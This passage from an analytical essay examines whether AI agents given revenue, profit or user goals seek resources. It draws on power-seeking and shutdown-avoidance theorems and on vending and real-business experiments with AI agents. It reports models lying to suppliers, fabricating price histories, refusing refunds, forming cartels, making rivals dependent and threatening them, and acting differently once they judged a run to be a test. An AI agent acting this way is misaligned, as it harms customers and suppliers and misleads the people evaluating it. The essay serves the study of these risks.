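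Without that correction, liability restrains a rich firm more than a poor one. It can even give an agent a reason to keep assets out of the firm, for example by renting equipment instead of buying it, because a court couldn't seize rented equipment to pay the firm's debts.

### What the firm owns and what the agent controls

In the theorems, the agent that gains a resource also decides how to use it, whereas companies separate ownership from use. AI agents generally can't own property, which is why Salib and Goldstein proposed giving them that right. When an agent earns money or buys servers, the company or someone else legally owns them.

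Only control matters for the theorems. An agent can control things its company doesn't own and lack control over things the company does own.

| | The agent can use it without approval | The agent needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| The company owns it | An advertising budget | Cash above the agent's spending limit |
| Someone else owns it | Rented servers, or a customer's account that the agent can log in to | A supplier's warehouse |

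Suppose an agent can spend up to $5,000 without approval. If the company borrows $1 million, its balance sheet changes, but the agent can still spend only $5,000 on its own. If the company then raises the limit to $50,000, the agent's options grow although the company has acquired nothing. The company would need to track permissions and passwords as well as assets to know whether its agent was gathering resources.

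How much the agent gains from control depends on whether its objective matches the owners'. In the pricing model, an agent rewarded for revenue could double the revenue that profit-seeking owners would choose, if it set the price and capital itself and only had to break even. An agent rewarded for users could more than double the number of users. Both would therefore benefit from taking the decisions away from the owners. An agent rewarded for profit would make the same choices as the owners, so it would gain nothing from control unless it knew more about the market or could act faster.

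A company that rewards its agent for revenue in order to influence rivals deliberately creates this kind of disagreement. It wants an agent that expands further than a profit maximizer would, but the agent has a reason to resist if the company later asks it to stop expanding.

An agent can gain control without its owners losing any. Both can use the same password, and owners who raise a spending limit can lower it again. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate decisions to AI systems may keep the right to overrule them, ways to replace them and institutions that can change the arrangement. Turner and colleagues leave open when seeking POWER disempowers others. They mention earlier work on games with an agent and a human player, which measured how much the human's actions could affect what the human later observed. An agent that minimized this influence behaved adversarially,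 while agents that maximized it were helpful. Revenue, profit and user count don't measure the owners' influence, so an agent with one of these goals would reduce or preserve that influence only as a side effect or as a means to its goal.

The terms of a purchase can matter more here than its size. If the agent rents 400 servers by the month, the owners can cancel them at the next renewal. If it signs a ten-year lease on 100, the lease belongs to the company, but the agent has committed the owners to it for ten years.

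## Trained agents given business goals

In the pricing and contract examples, the agent always chooses the best policy for its objective. To get a real agent, a company can train a neural network with revenue as the reward, or put the revenue goal in the instructions of a model that a developer has already trained. Neither method guarantees that the agent will pursue revenue or find the best way to get it.

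### How reward shapes an agent

In policy-gradient training, a common kind of reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, a program scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, the adjustment after each action is

α × G × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in state s, and G is the total reward that follows. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of adjustment that makes the action more likely, and α sets the step size.

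The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier. If two sales emails are otherwise alike, one that leads to $100 in revenue gets ten times the reinforcement of one that leads to $10. The formula doesn't require the network to represent revenue or to seek it after training.

Turner, who led the work on the 2021 theorems, addresses this gap in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained on logged revenue would make a false entry in the log rather than a real sale that the log would miss. Turner doesn't expect training to produce such agents, because reward shapes a network's cognition without necessarily becoming its goal. An agent trained on revenue might learn the goal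 of closing deals, or it might just learn a sales routine.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO, so it doesn't cover an agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest. Turner also distinguishes the essay's claim from reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answers to a software test directly into the code. A system can do this without valuing reward for its own sake.

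Training can also miss the best policy because it reinforces only actions the agent tries. Suppose borrowing would greatly increase revenue, but the agent borrows in only one of every 10,000 cases. In the standard set-up with two actions, the average adjustment towards borrowing is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current probability of borrowing. This makes the adjustment about 2,500 times smaller than if the agent borrowed half the time. Training may end with an agent that sells well but has never learned to raise money.

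Turner's view of the theorems has changed. In an online debate, a critic argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex and a poor guide to skilled behaviour. The critic also suggested that neural networks might be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at long-term planning, and so could do well on almost any reward without seeking resources. Turner replied that optimal agents were a useful first approximation, and that if people can see that avoiding shutdown makes most goals easier to achieve, a much smarter agent should see it too.

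Turner later agreed that the critic had been "very right" and that ignoring the point had made the work much less useful. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about the goals an agent uses in its own planning, but not about optimal policies for a training reward. A company that accepts this view needs to know what goal its agent has learned, and the reward is only indirect evidence of that goal.

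### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to extend the theorems to learned goals. They define a training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. They assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal in this set.

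Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. In tests with the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Revenue has the same problem whenever other measures rise and fall with it. Suppose a company trains an agent on revenue by having it choose sales emails for the subscription business, where every subscriber adds to both revenue and profit. The email that wins the most subscribers also brings in the most revenue and profit, so the agent could have learned to pursue any of the three, or to get replies. The company might discover that the agent wasn't pursuing revenue only after it let the agent set prices and the agent made the service free.

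Krakovna and Kramar's main result concerns an agent that can choose to shut down in a situation it never met in training. If it shuts down, it visits the shutdown state only once, but it could instead reach other states and return to them indefinitely. For a patient enough agent, the expected discounted number of visits to one of these recurring states, V, is greater than 1.

If a compatible goal makes shutdown optimal, one visit to the shutdown state must be worth at least V visits to the recurring state, so the shutdown state has the higher reward. Swapping the two rewards lets the agent collect the higher one V times by avoiding shutdown, so shutdown is no longer optimal. The swap doesn't affect any state from training, so the new goal is also compatible. With n suitable recurring states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

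The firm that can wind down, stay Small, go Regional or go National has three such states if none of them appeared in training. The agent reaches Small after a year, so V for Small is 1/(1 − γ), which is above 1 for any positive γ. It needs another year to reach Regional or National, so V for those is γ/(1 − γ), which is above 1 if γ exceeds 0.5. An agent with γ above 0.5 would keep trading under at least three quarters of the compatible goals.

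If the training reward was revenue, that fraction is hard to interpret. An agent that learned to value revenue would never choose to close, so there would be nothing to count. If it learned something else, the fraction depends on the assumption that all goals compatible with its training are equally likely. Some of those goals give a closed firm an enormous reward, because the agent never saw a closed firm in training. A network is more likely to learn a goal based on things it saw, such as orders and customers, and a closed firm has neither.

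Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, which rules out a learned profit goal in a firm that might lose money. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't solve this. Adding 5 to each of the failing firm's yearly profits gives rewards of 5 if closed, 4 if Small, 3 if Regional and 0 if National. The agent gets 5 once for closing or 4 every year for staying Small, so if γ is above 0.2, it keeps open a firm that a profit maximizer would close.

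The theorem also requires that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. An agent moved from a simulator to a real market might meet this condition, but one that could keep running the business it trained on would not. Krakovna and Kramar call for more work on how likely their assumptions are to hold, including the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all. Like the earlier theorems, their result is about avoiding shutdown, not acquiring resources.

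### Agents running real businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real and simulated businesses, gives existing models a business goal in a prompt. The models aren't trained on the money they make, so the experiments show how models with many kinds of earlier training respond to an instruction to make a profit.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each thought up and ran five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and a way to take payments, and its agent could create other agents to help. The agents couldn't contact strangers to make sales. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and offer something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026, and after 77 hours all 15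 had lost money.

| Model | Sales in all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The benchmark ranks models by profit. Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent only $65 per business on advertising, Faisal reports. Fable would have come first if the ranking had used number of sales. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses on profit. When customers take time to find, a short deadline can make doing nothing more profitable than running a business.

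None of this looks like the kind of accumulation that motivated the theorems. Even the Gemini businesses lost only about a quarter of their starting money on average, and a loss can come from caution, bad ideas or too little time. The sales and losses also aren't evidence of whether the agents misled anyone.

Other real businesses have struggled for longer. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop that was losing money quickly in September. It also describes an AI-powered vending machine, built with Andon Labs' help, that went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock. An optimal profit maximizer would have kept the goods it needed for later sales.

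The clearest case of an agent acquiring more than it needed comes from a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in mid-April Andon Labs gave a Gemini-based agent called Mona a $21,000 budget and told it to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. Mona arranged electricity, permits and suppliers and hired staff, but within about a month it had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink.

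Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, along with 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona ordered too much because its earlier orders had fallen outside its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. If so, the surplus is evidence of poor memory, even though a count of the agent's purchases would have looked like evidence of resource-seeking.

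The first well-known experiment of this kind was Anthropic's *Project Vend* in 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They prompted the model to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers, and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic describes the shop as close to success but notes its "curious" failures.

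Andon Labs also monitors its real vending agents for misbehaviour. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists power-seeking, deception and reward hacking as separate things to look for, and says the network was still small enough for staff to check almost every customer interaction by hand.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers go out of business or try to cheat it, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row.

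The prompt tells the model to maximize profits and its bank balance, and specifies that only the balance at the end of the year counts. Since the starting balance is fixed and unsold stock is worth nothing at the end, this amounts to maximizing the year's cash profit. Cash is both the main resource and the score, so a large balance shows only that the model did its task well. Evidence of resource-seeking has to come from what else the model acquired.

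Claude Fable 5.2 acquired too little in a run that Andon Labs reported in November 2026. It came twelfth, according to 新智元's Chinese report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model identified the run as a test and recalled details from a paper about the benchmark. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, too small for wholesale prices.

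Some of these suspicions were correct, because the benchmark includes dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds. But an agent that suspects every trading partner of being fake may invest less than it would in a business it believed was real. If so, its restraint in the test is weak evidence about what it would do for a real company.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) tested the three models in six solo runs each, then in four arena games where they competed by running vending machines at the same location. All three lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window or its reasoning showed that it had deliberately made up the number.

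| Model | Average solo balance | Average arena balance | Other misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Kept goods it was never charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Refused customers' refunds |

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The supplier matched the $1.00 price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as months of past prices.

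Goods that a supplier forgets to charge for come close to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's free lunch, because they cost the agent nothing and its final balance doesn't depend on how the supplier fares. GPT-6 Sol kept such goods, as an optimal profit maximizer would if it expected no penalty. The model gained at the supplier's expense, but the goods were ordinary stock that it could sell, so keeping them doesn't suggest a general drive to accumulate.

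Deception wasn't necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra, which predates the model in the real-business test, averaged $15,515, more than all three, and Andon Labs says it never lied.

The balances also leave out the models' own computing costs. A simulated year cost $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting the fees cuts Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381. An agent judged only by its bank balance has no reason to save computing power that someone else pays for, even if its prompt describes the goal as profit.

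### Control over rivals

In the arena, agents can gain influence over other firms as well as stock and cash. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another under false names. Opus 5 expanded from retail into wholesaling. This went beyond its assigned task, though selling to other firms is also an ordinary way to earn money.

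Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes a more worrying plan. Fable 5 considered supplying a competitor, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain," and intended to use this position to dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs had already seen Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and an early model called Mythos Preview use supply this way. Mythos Preview threatened to cut off a competitor that had come to depend on it.

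These are the closest examples in the vending experiments to the concern, based on the theorems, that agents will disempower others. Control over a rival's supplies is useful for many goals, and the prompt didn't ask for it. But the competitor's prices directly affected the score, so the profit goal can explain the plan in a market with only a few sellers. The Mythos Preview test also had unusually high stakes, because agents were told in the prompt that all but the most profitable would be shut down. An agent that then tries to survive may just be following its instructions.

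The same goal didn't produce this behaviour in every model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8, although the model still fixed prices. It made much less money than Opus 4.7, partly because it sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers. It also left its machine mostly empty. Opus 4.8 may lack the skill to make a rival dependent on it, so the absence of power-seeking could reflect weaker performance as well as better training.

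### Collusion

Price-fixing and resource acquisition are separate findings, because an agent can do either without the other. For example, joining a cartel can raise an agent's profit without giving it more stock, money or permissions.

Opus 4.8 considered whether collusion was against the rules, then agreed to collude and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. It threatened a price war against agents that broke the agreement. Andon Labs thought that when Opus 4.8 rejected unethical plans, it did so mostly to avoid the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics.

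In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models had the same tendency to collude, a gap at least this large would appear about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, giving it more chances to collude. After allowing for this, Andon Labs still found that Fable 5 sent coordinating emails at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate.

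Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting a cartel as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easy the behaviour is to detect than on how harmful it is. Fable 5 also reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were part of the simulation, so it might treat real customers better.

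Collusion rose and then fell in later models. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. It also broke 11 truces and paid only $8.54 in refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Andon Labs reports that the successor model, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

Opus 5.5 also made less money than Opus 5 in the solo runs ($9,235 versus $11,182). Its refusal to collude can't explain that difference, because a solo run has no rivals. All of these models had a profit goal, so the large differences in collusion probably come from their training rather than the goal in the prompt. Andon Labs argues that models misbehave when their training environments reward it, but the vending tests cover only finished models, so they can't confirm this.

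### Changing only the objective

Vending-Bench compares different models on the same goal, so it doesn't test whether a revenue, profit or user-count goal makes an agent acquire more. To test that, an experimenter would have to give one model different goals in the same business.

One version of the simulation could score the agent on its final bank balance, another on the year's total revenue, and a third on the number of different customers. Each agent would have the same suppliers, starting money and market. The experimenter could then offer all three the same loans, extra machines, market data and higher spending limits, at several prices. Offers that cost money would be a better test than free ones, which all three agents should accept. For example, if a second machine brought in $3,000 a year and cost $4,000 to run, a profit maximizer should refuse it, while a revenue maximizer should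 accept it if it had the money to cover the loss.

Another test would be to give trained agents an outside grant. In the pricing model, an investor's money left the profit agent's capital unchanged but about doubled that of the other two agents. If trained agents' purchases didn't respond to the grant in roughly this way, the theory of optimal agents would predict their behaviour poorly.

The experimenter would also have to distinguish useful acquisition from mistakes like Mona's gloves. One way is to vary how useful a resource is. If an agent buys extra servers when they would attract customers and stops when they wouldn't, it is probably buying them as a means to its goal. If it buys the same number in both cases, it may have misunderstood the task or forgotten its earlier orders.

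A comparison of objectives also needs enough runs, because five per objective could detect only large effects. Andon Labs' September 2026 leaderboard, which averages five runs per model, lists Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094 and Opus 4.7 at $10,937 ± $1,181. The $245 gap is much smaller than either margin.

Misconduct would need a separate count, because the reasons for it differ by objective. An agent scored on profit can gain from a cartel that keeps prices high. An agent scored on its number of customers can gain when its rivals raise their prices and it keeps its own low, so it might propose a cartel and then undercut it. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in the test that Vending Times describes. It suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, although its goal was profit.

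Prompting a model to maximize revenue can't show what rewarding it for revenue would teach it. To test this, an experimenter could train three copies of a model in the same simulated business, rewarding one for revenue, one for profit and one for user count, and then prompt each copy with all three goals in turn in a new business. If the copy trained on revenue kept taking loans that lost money when told to maximize profit, training would have given it a tendency that the prompt couldn't override. If every copy borrowed according to the goal in its prompt, the company's instructions would matter more than the reward it had used in training. The training business would need some months in which revenue, profit and user count favoured different choices, since otherwise all three copies could learn the same goal.
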